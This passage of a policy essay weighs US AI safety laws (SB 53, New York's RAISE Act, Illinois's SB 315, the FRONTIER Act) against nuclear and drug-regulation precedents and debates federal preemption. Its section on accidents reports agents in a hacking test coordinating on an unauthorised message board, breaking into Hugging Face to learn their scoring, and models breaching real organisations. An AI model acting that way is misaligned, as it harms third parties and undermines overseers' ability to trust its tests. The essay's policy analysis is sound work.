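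The first two reasons don't explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, since it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also ignores how people use a model. The main difference is that SB 53 is lighter. It contains no ban on release and no duty of reasonable care, and its top penalty is $1 million. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that the law is narrower than earlier proposals, which had included outside audits and a "kill switch". Newsom's working group on frontier AI had also reported by then, so legislators could build on its recommendations. Safety advocates accepted the lighter version. The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* lists the campaign groups Encode and Secure AI Project among the sponsors of SB 53.

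### Does compliance cost 1% of training?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that laws like SB 53 and RAISE would barely affect the American lead over China, and roughly estimated their cost to support this. He started with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and put their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he rounded the total up to $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Testing would add 0.1% to the cost at the lower figure and about 0.03% at the higher.

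Alexander asked some people who work at AI companies whether this was realistic. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs, or $250 million on a $25 billion run.

Almost every input is a guess. Alexander estimated the two budgets himself and added the allowance for salaries "for the sake of argument". The training cost was a forecast with no source. The 1% came from informal conversations with an unknown number of people, some of whom may have wanted safety laws to look cheap or expensive.

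The result depends most on the cost of training, and a model can cross the legal threshold for far less than $25 billion. SB 1047 set its threshold at $100 million of compute. Testing that cost $25 million would add 25% to the cost of a run that size. It would also take 5% of the annual revenue of a company that earned $500 million, just enough to be covered by the enacted laws. Such a company could probably comply for much less, since none of the enacted laws sets a minimum amount of testing. Still, Alexander's 1% describes the richest few developers and may be too low for the smallest ones covered.

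The cost estimate may well be too high for the richest developers. The New York and California legislatures found that the major AI companies already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. If a company would have run the same tests anyway, the law adds only reporting, legal advice and the loss of the freedom to stop testing later. For OpenAI or Google, the added cost could easily be less than 0.1% of the cost of a training run.

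Delay could burden a company more than testing does. If a new model brought in $10 billion a year (an invented figure), each week of delay would postpone about $190 million of revenue, over seven times Alexander's whole budget for testing. The enacted laws don't require delay, but a company's lawyers might cause some by checking every document before release. The delay would probably be longest in the first year and shrink as the work became routine.

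No estimate of what these laws cost seems to be based on actual spending. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so developers must have some idea of what it costs them, but none appears to have published a figure. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which may produce the first figures based on actual spending, though only for regulators' costs.

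For the leading companies, then, 1% is a reasonable upper guess for a law like SB 53, far below the 17% forecast for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. Critics who call SB 53 ruinous have a weak case, though those who warn that more regulation will follow have a better one.

### Do small demands grow?

Critics argue that a cheap law makes an expensive one more likely. Once a state has defined frontier models, chosen an agency and started to collect reports, legislators can add duties with a short amendment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a transparency law costs $50 million a year and raises the chance of a licensing law from 10% to 12%. If licensing would cost $10 billion a year, the extra two percentage points add $200 million a year in expected costs, four times the direct cost of the transparency law.

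The laws do leave room for expansion. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend every year whether its definitions need updating, and its preamble suggests that smaller developers may need regulating later. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements without a new vote by the legislature. Newsom also presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and within a year Illinois had copied it and added yearly audits. The Illinois bill met little resistance, passing the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

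Over a slightly longer period, though, the demands shrank before they grew. SB 1047 had already included audits, so Illinois revived an old request. New York's law also became lighter before it was enacted. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes a bill that, like SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An earlier Senate draft would have covered any company that had trained a frontier model for more than $5 million and spent over $100 million on compute.

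Governor Kathy Hochul complained in a memorandum that New York's RAISE Act would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with SB 53. The final law also has lower fines than earlier drafts and lacks their audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

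Many advocates wanted more than SB 53 all along and will keep asking for it, which supports the critics. But two governors blocked or cut back the heavier versions, so this history gives less support to the idea that light laws automatically lead to heavy ones. A growing burden also isn't necessarily overregulation, because incident reports are meant to reveal serious dangers so that legislators can respond, with stricter rules if needed.

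Alexander argues that a light law could make a heavy one less likely. Governments tend to overreact after a disaster, as they did with aviation after the September 11 attacks, so a light rule that prevents an early AI accident may also prevent an overreaction. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the rule preventing accidents, and a requirement to publish a safety plan may not prevent many.

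The argument is better judged by what advocates want next and what it would cost. Alexander heard that, besides outside audits, they would ask for a way to verify where advanced chips are. He guessed, without a calculation, that the two together would add "maybe another 1%" to training costs.

This seems about right or too high for audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has obeyed the law and followed its own framework. The auditor doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so a bad report can embarrass a company but can't stop a launch. Developers may require auditors to work on their premises and forbid them to take notes, which reduces the danger of leaks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) counts the audit among the most burdensome parts of the law, but only an extraordinarily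 expensive team of auditors would cost $250 million a year.

The cost of chip location checks is harder to estimate. Chip makers and data centres would bear it first, and its size depends on whether existing chips can report their location after a software update or need new hardware. An update would probably add much less than 1% to the cost of chips that sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. New hardware could cost more and would take years to reach most data centres.

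A pause would cost far more than 1%. Suppose a developer owns $100 billion of data centres that last five years. If they stood idle for a year, the developer would waste $20 billion, 80 times the $250 million in Alexander's higher estimate. The real waste would be smaller because the chips could still run existing models, but everyone would also wait longer for whatever better models could do. A licensing law with long waits for approval would have similar effects on a smaller scale. So would a ban like the one in SB 1047, but only if a model failed its developer's own tests.

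Calls for a pause predate laws like SB 53 and didn't grow out of them. In March 2023, before Wiener had introduced SB 1047, thousands of people, many of them AI researchers, signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In October 2025 another open letter called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Some advocates support SB 53 but oppose a pause, and others want both. Pause AI wants a treaty, which a state legislature can't make.

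## Does regulating a technology early do lasting harm?

Even a cheap law can do lasting harm if it commits a government to a bad approach that later governments don't undo. Critics who expect this to happen with AI rely on three premises:

1. Early rules rest on poor information. Nobody knows yet which uses of the technology will be dangerous or which safeguards will work.
2. Governments rarely repeal rules. Officials, consultants and established firms adapt to them, so a mistake can last for decades.
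3. The people who lose from a delayed technology are invisible. A patient who dies because a drug arrived five years late never learns that the drug could have existed, and doesn't complain to a legislator.

Together these premises imply that too much regulation is harder to correct than too little, because the news covers accidents but not the products that regulation prevented. A legislator who accepts this should wait to regulate until the harms are clear, even if that allows some accidents.

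The argument assumes that a country can recover from the accidents it learns from. Countries did recover from accidents with cars and medicines, but safety advocates fear that they won't recover from an engineered pandemic or an AI that escapes control. The second premise also has exceptions, such as Colorado's AI Act, which the state replaced before it took effect. Nuclear power and medicines have a much longer record of regulation.

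### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, according to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). Plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Researchers on both sides of the dispute agree that safety rules caused some of the increase but disagree about how much.

The widest comparison is a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. It compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the United States was an outlier. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American reactors under construction at the time ended up with a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times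 as long to build. The researchers thought that licensing, regulatory delays and orders to modify existing work contributed significantly, but they didn't estimate how much.

Nordhaus later put more of the blame on regulation. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he argues that costs jumped twice, in the early 1970s and the early 1980s, each time after a major revision of the safety rules. He concedes that wages, materials and a lack of standard designs also mattered, and that state regulation gave utilities little reason to keep costs down.

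Estimates of how much regulation contributed to the first jump vary widely. Nordhaus finds that reactors completed after the new rules of the early 1970s cost about 25% more on average, while IFP cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation. Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that costs rose by 190% among reactors begun from 1967 onward and finished before the accident. Most of that rise would have other causes if Nordhaus's figure is right, but very little of it would if the 1980 figure is.

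In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler agree that the accident led to stricter and more expensive rules. But they point out that 40% of American cancellations came before it, and that costs rose over time in almost every country. The exception is South Korea, whose figures come from its nuclear utility and have not been independently audited. If costs rose under so many different regulators, American rules can't be the whole explanation. Koomey and colleagues also object that the 2016 study left out interest on loans. Including it would, if anything, help Nordhaus's case, because interest makes every regulatory delay more expensive.

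*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks the costs of a standard American design into 61 parts. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Stricter rules and poor planning both required more engineers and inspectors, so the 72% can't all be attributed to regulation.

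The team then studied why the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in, rose from 1976 to 2017. It attributed roughly 30% of the increase to regulators and other safety staff interfering with work on site. Another 30% came from research and new designs, some of which also aimed at safety. The remaining 40% or so came from productivity falling for other reasons, such as crews waiting for tools and materials. The 30% for interference is the part most directly linked to regulation, but regulation's total share could be higher. The figure also can't be applied to whole plants, because the study covered only the building's materials and labour, which were 3–4% of a plant's total cost.

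Much of the damage came from rules that changed during construction. A site could employ 5,000 people, and a new requirement might force them to tear out finished work or stop while engineers redrew the plans. Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that after Three Mile Island, the power to order such changes raised costs more than any other regulatory instrument.

Some of the changes corrected real mistakes. IFP notes that designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault. The regulators' early ignorance did harm, as the first premise predicts, but partly because their first rules were too weak and fixing them was expensive. An AI developer can usually revise a safety plan for far less than it costs to rebuild a concrete wall. A rule that stopped a training run halfway would be more like having to rebuild the wall.

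Jason Crawford, who writes the blog Roots of Progress, credits containment buildings and other good engineering with helping to prevent casualties at Three Mile Island. But he objects that nuclear regulators had to review and approve each plant while having no incentive to balance costs against benefits. He wants AI to have good safety engineering without that kind of agency.

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, answer such complaints by defending the principle that exposure to radiation should be "as low as reasonably achievable". The word "reasonably" already covers cost, because an operator may stop when a further reduction would be too expensive for what it achieves. They add that critics blame the principle for delays that have many other causes, and that nuclear power owes its good safety record to the rules critics want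 to relax.

Both sides could be right, since Guerra and Khlaaf defend a principle and Crawford criticises an incentive. An official may lose his career if he approves a reactor that melts down, but he probably loses nothing if he delays a safe one by five years, so he can apply even a balanced principle far too cautiously. Guerra and Khlaaf accept that applicants may sometimes be overcautious to secure approval, but they would fix this case by case and keep the principle.

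Crawford's objection applies to a licensing system for AI. It has little force against a transparency law, under which no official approves anything.

### New medicines

Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. The Kefauver–Harris Amendments of 1962 also required proof that the drug works and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more control over drug trials.

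Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used a model of the drug market before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the amendments. The model predicted 41 a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the FDA. In Peltzman's data, companies introduced only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

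Having fewer drugs isn't necessarily a loss, because Congress wanted to keep ineffective ones off the market. Peltzman therefore used expert ratings of drugs to compare the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective drugs with the benefits they lost from effective ones. The lost benefits were much larger. He estimated that the net harm was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

His result depends on the assumption that companies would have kept finding drugs at the earlier rate. Defenders of the FDA replied that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. But the number of new drugs fell more sharply in the United States than elsewhere, so the amendments probably caused a good part of the decline. A harder problem is that eight years of data can't reveal much about rare disasters. A law that prevents one terrible drug every 30 years could seem to do only harm for most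 of that time, and so could a law that prevents an AI catastrophe.

Congress passed the amendments in response to a rare disaster in which thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* describes how news reports about Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who had helped keep the pill off the American market, built public support for stricter rules.

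Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. The drug did help people sleep, so a requirement to prove that it worked would not have stopped it. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute (2024), go further and argue that the FDA would probably have approved it eventually. They cite two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 amendments would not have kept it out. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, they call the amendments a worse tragedy than the birth defects because of the drugs that were never developed as a result.

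This criticism of the amendments is persuasive, but it leaves out what Kelsey's caution achieved. Her delay protected American children, but only because other people had taken the drug first and the evidence from Europe arrived while the application was still waiting. By the same reasoning, delaying a powerful AI model makes sense only if somebody will learn something in the meantime, from tests or from limited use.

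The history since 1962 partly supports the second premise. Drugmakers must still prove that a drug works, but Congress and the FDA have created many ways to speed up approval. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that more than half of the products approved from 1980 to 2022 had at least one special designation or faster pathway. Since 1992, more than one in ten new drugs have used accelerated approval, which is based on an indirect sign that a drug works, such as a shrinking tumour. Governments can evidently loosen a strict rule, but loosening this one took decades.

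### Do costly rules protect large companies?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics fear that leading AI developers will help write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. A few companies, along with the officials who regulate them, would then control the most powerful AI. Someone who worries more about concentrated power than about accidents could therefore reject even an effective safety rule.

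Costly rules can shrink an industry even when no one is trying to shrink it. IFP reports that nuclear-grade parts need so much testing and paperwork that many manufacturers don't bother to make them. The remaining suppliers face little competition, and some parts cost 50 times as much as ordinary industrial ones. Large firms can bear such fixed costs more easily than small ones, as with Colorado's assessments.

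Safety advocates reply that the revenue threshold in the enacted state laws spares small firms, so OpenAI has to pay for compliance and a start-up doesn't. If anything, this slightly favours newcomers. The largest companies also haven't acted as if safety laws help them, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047.

Revenue thresholds address the worry about compliance costs, but regulators may still depend on a handful of companies for information and staff. Under a licensing system, officials could also decide which company may release its best model, and a company with good connections might get a decision sooner. Frontier AI is already concentrated because training costs so much, as defenders of licensing can point out, but a licence would add a political barrier that might remain after training became cheaper. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to be wary of licensing,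 though it is a weak argument against a transparency law.

### Do accidents bring harsher rules than foresight?

Many safety advocates share Alexander's view that a light law now could prevent a harsher one after a disaster. If they are right, someone who dislikes heavy regulation should support light regulation early.

An essay in Just Security warns that AI could face a public backlash like the one against nuclear power. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power, but by 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. The essay cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. To avoid a similar outcome for AI, it recommends testing advanced models and creating a central system for reporting incidents, which would let the government aim new rules at specific dangers.

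The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded to the Three Mile Island accident by suspending reactor licensing for a time and imposing hundreds of new requirements, some on plants already running. Yet Nordhaus notes that long-term studies found no detectable effect of the accident on public health.

Thalidomide had a similar effect on drug law. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill began largely as an attempt to lower drug prices and lacked support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*. After the disaster, Congress hurriedly passed a heavily revised version without most of the price competition measures. The bill's new requirement to prove that drugs work had little to do with what had gone wrong.

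These cases are evidence that accidents lead to harsh rules, but much weaker evidence that early rules prevent accidents. Reactors already needed a licence before Three Mile Island, and drug makers already had to prove safety before thalidomide. The 72% figure may also exaggerate the effect of Three Mile Island, since the American nuclear industry was in trouble before 1979.

Better use of existing knowledge might have helped more at Three Mile Island than additional rules. Guerra and Khlaaf describe a 1975 government study that rated the type of accident that later happened there as one of the most probable. The commission had moved away from the study because of its technical gaps, and the plant's operators lacked the training to understand what was going wrong.

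AI had its own warning in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Those that joined the attack apparently did so largely to find out how the test's scoring worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

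The political response over the next two months was fairly mild. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI itself asked for mandatory national rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press describes in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The United States and China also agreed to set up their incident channel, which doesn't bind AI companies either.

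Three Mile Island didn't visibly harm anyone's health either, so the lack of casualties alone doesn't explain the mild response. Trump's hostility to AI regulation surely mattered. Another likely reason is that in 1979 a federal agency already had the power to stop licensing reactors, but in 2026 no agency had that power over AI models. This complicates the advocates' argument, because an agency that exists before an accident may understand it better but can also overreact faster. A disaster that killed people could still produce a harsh AI law, and Congress would probably start from an existing bill, as it did in 1962.

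### Rules that governments can correct

Both sides have reason to want rules that are easy to correct. One tool is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A bad law that would normally stay in force then expires if legislators do nothing. A good law could expire the same way, perhaps because of a deadlock over something else. A company might also put off expensive safety work in the hope that the law will expire. Legislators could reduce both problems by setting the date several years ahead and requiring a review of the law's costs and benefits well before the vote.

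Legislators can also write a rule that takes effect only when specific evidence appears. For example, a law could require stronger security and a delayed release if tests showed that a model substantially helped untrained people make a biological weapon. Developers of harmless models would pay only for the tests. This answers the complaint that early rules rest on guesses, and it lets the government prepare its response before an accident.

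Such a rule depends on the quality of its tests. A developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to test thoroughly, so outsiders should do at least some of the testing. Models may also interfere with the tests, as agents did when they attacked Hugging Face to learn about their own scoring. If a dangerous ability appeared suddenly, the evidence might come too late to help, so anyone who thinks this likely will want some precautions from the start.

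The experience of nuclear power suggests another safeguard: applying new requirements only to models whose training hasn't begun. Regulators would need an exception for urgent dangers, defined narrowly enough that they couldn't treat every change as urgent.

If a government chooses licensing, it can deal with Crawford's complaint about incentives by making the regulator publish how much each delay harms the public. A firm deadline would put more pressure on officials, but it could also push them to approve a system they don't understand. Guerra and Khlaaf make this objection to Trump's May 2025 order, which gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor, even if the design had no safety record. The FDA's accelerated approval may be a better model. A developer could release a system to a limited group of users on early evidence of safety, then expand access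 as the evidence improved.

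## Should one federal law replace state AI laws?

Nearly all the American AI laws described so far come from the states. Congress could override them with a single federal law, but that would reduce the burden on companies only if the federal rules were lighter. Since 2025, proposals from politicians in Washington have ranged from overriding state AI laws without replacing them, to setting a light national standard, to imposing rules much stricter than SB 53.

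### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption complain about a patchwork of state laws, in which fifty legislatures each write their own definitions, deadlines and duties. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025 and 131 that they enacted. CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, warns that companies may have to build a different version of a product for each state. If Texas and California had conflicting rules, a firm with offices in both might stop using an AI tool altogether.

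The burden is heaviest for small firms, because a company has to learn a state's rules however little it sells there. Suppose, with invented figures, that adapting a product to one state's law costs $20,000 and that 20 states have such laws. The $400,000 total is trivial for Google but could bankrupt a start-up with $1 million in revenue. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that a patchwork of state laws therefore protects the large companies that many supporters of regulation distrust. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, though those laws may not apply to all of them.

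The number of bills overstates the problem, because nearly nine in ten had not become law and laws that differ don't always conflict. A company can often follow the strictest version everywhere, which is cheaper than running fifty compliance programmes, though it lets one large state set the rules for the whole country. Laws that contradict each other are harder to deal with. At a debate, CCIA president Matt Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that make websites verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

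The patchwork argument is strong for laws about how businesses use AI, like Colorado's, because these laws apply to many small firms and each state may define an important decision differently. It is weak for frontier safety laws because California, New York and Illinois largely copied one another's laws, and the main duties in them don't apply to small firms.

### The $600 billion estimate

Wagener estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. Of this, $39 billion would come from cheaper contracts. He expects the government to spend about $1.3 trillion on consultants, lawyers and other professional services over ten years, and he cites CCIA research that workers who use AI are 15% more productive. He assumes that uniform rules would raise AI use by 20%, which gives a 3% productivity gain, and that contractors would pass the savings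 on as lower prices.

He offers no evidence for the 20%, and his multiplication is correct only if he means 20 percentage points. If half of these workers already used AI, a 20% rise would add only a tenth of them, and the saving would be about $20 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That is about $659 billion in 2035, with smaller gains in earlier years. He then assumes the federal government will collect 17.3% of the gains in tax, the same share it collects of GDP on average.

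The arithmetic is correct, but Wagener credits the entire gain from AI to preemption by comparing an economy that gets the full benefit of AI with the Congressional Budget Office's ordinary forecast. This assumes state laws would stop AI from raising productivity at all, but he argues only that they would slow it down a lot. If they held back a tenth of the gain, preemption would bring in about $56 billion in tax, and the total saving would be under $100 billion. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the gain state laws would hold back.

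Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the saving at up to $269 billion. That version assumed a larger productivity gain for contractors, 25% instead of 15%, but it held the extra GDP at $120 billion a year, while the later version let it grow. The estimate more than doubled because Wagener changed his assumptions about AI and the economy, not because he learned anything new about state laws. Both versions leave out any harm that state laws prevent. The $600 billion figure is a reasonable rough guess at what AI could add to federal finances, but it is hardly evidence about preemption.

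### The case for state laws

Opponents of preemption reply that states regulate AI because Congress hasn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy", which can try different approaches and let Congress copy the ones that work. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, Butler (2025), who directs the privacy group EPIC, finds no evidence that AI companies can't comply with the existing laws. He would welcome a federal law that matched the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle any direct contradictions, since federal law already overrides conflicting state law.

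The laboratory argument works better for some laws than others. If Colorado regulates hiring software and Kansas doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to applicants in the two states. They can't do the same with SB 53, because developers release the same models in every state. Still, states can test how to word and enforce a law. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that a federal draft copied parts of SB 53 almost word for word.

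Some supporters of preemption want only a pause in state lawmaking. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), several organisations ask Congress to override some state laws temporarily while it writes a national framework. Fiefia said of one proposal that "three years is a lifetime in AI," and he thinks even a short freeze would be too long.

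Recent events support him. In early 2026 the White House was still dismissing warnings about AI and national security. In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, and by May officials were considering requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some models. States under a freeze could not have changed course that quickly. A freeze might also remove the pressure on Congress to write permanent rules, because companies would already have what they wanted.

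Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, shares the worry about a freeze but thinks the federal government would regulate frontier AI much better than the states. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed rules. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and lets developers pay them, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a minimal safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Bullock would accept a trade in which Congress took over audits, transparency and incident reporting, and states gave up only their laws on those subjects.

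### From a moratorium to a federal floor

Congress first tried to stop state regulation without replacing it. In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz's version covered nearly all state and local AI laws, and he later tied it to federal broadband funds. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the plan, argued that states could have lost access to $500 million in new money and probably to the whole $42.5 billion programme. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote shows that almost no senator would defend a ten-year ban with no federal rules behind it, but some of the 99 might accept preemption as part of a stronger law.

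Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn to pass it in the annual defence bill and failed, partly because several Republicans considered it an attack on states' rights. Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the order told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some of the broadband money.

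*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied, "An executive order can't block states." He was right about the law. A president can order lawsuits and may be able to withhold some money, but he can't repeal a state statute. The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify onerous state laws, but the review was still stalled in spring 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

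Political pressure worked better, at least once. Fiefia had introduced HB 286, a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. The conflict evidently did Fiefia no lasting damage. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

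On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its four-page framework did not itself override any state laws. An essay in Just Security objects that the proposal uses phrases such as "undue burden", which have no established meaning in federal preemption law. If Congress used them, companies and states could spend years in court settling which state laws still applied.

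Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a trade instead in a 269-page draft they released on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

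Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Courts look at a state law's effect as well as its label. When California banned the sale of certain pig meat, for example, the Supreme Court treated the ban as an attempt to regulate slaughterhouses, which federal law didn't allow. A court could similarly decide that a state law on children's chatbots regulates development if a company can obey it only by retraining its model. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

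On 12 June the government used its export control powers to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the decision was wise, officials were improvising with powers that Congress had not designed for AI. Bullock expects more of this if Congress passes nothing, which is an argument for acting quickly.

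Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into separate bills and introduced the one on frontier safety, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the ban appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new". The summary mentions no three-year limit, so this narrower ban might last longer than the one in the June draft.

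Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the draft, backed the new bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the preemption and says whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

The FRONTIER Act is much stricter than the state laws it would replace. A developer that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years would have to let a licensed outside organisation judge whether its safety measures were good enough. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development or release. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal possible, and a company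 that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million per violation per day.

The bill would also do little for the small firms cited in the patchwork argument. It would replace a few similar laws that apply to very large companies, but leave in place the varied state rules for businesses that use AI in hiring or lending. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill.

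On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws survive. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. According to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

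*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that could get a floor vote in December. At the start of December, Trahan had not published the full text of the new version and the House had not voted. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

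### What a floor would do to Illinois's SB 315

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would replace the core of Illinois's SB 315, including its safety plans, yearly audits and incident reports, with federal rules on the same subjects. If the federal law set only a floor, Illinois could keep any of these requirements that protected the public more than the federal version did.

It could be difficult to compare the federal bill with Illinois's SB 315. For a company as large as OpenAI, the federal rules look stricter, because an outside organisation would judge the quality of its safety work, which an Illinois auditor doesn't do. But SB 315 covers some companies that the federal audits would miss. For example, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that has trained a frontier model and spent $900 million on AI in three years would need an audit under SB 315 but not under the federal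 bill, whose audit duty begins at $1 billion of spending.

A court that compared the two laws as a whole might decide that the federal one was more protective, and this developer would then escape audits. If the court compared them company by company, SB 315 would apply only to developers in the gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. Unless the bill assigns that decision to an agency, judges will probably make it, and developers may wait years for an answer.

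A floor would also let Illinois pass stricter laws later, such as a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Safety advocates want a floor for this reason. Companies have little to gain from one, because they would have to obey the new federal rules and could still face stricter ones from any state. The main benefit to them would be that weaker state rules would disappear, which would save some duplicate paperwork.

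### The super PACs and the midterms

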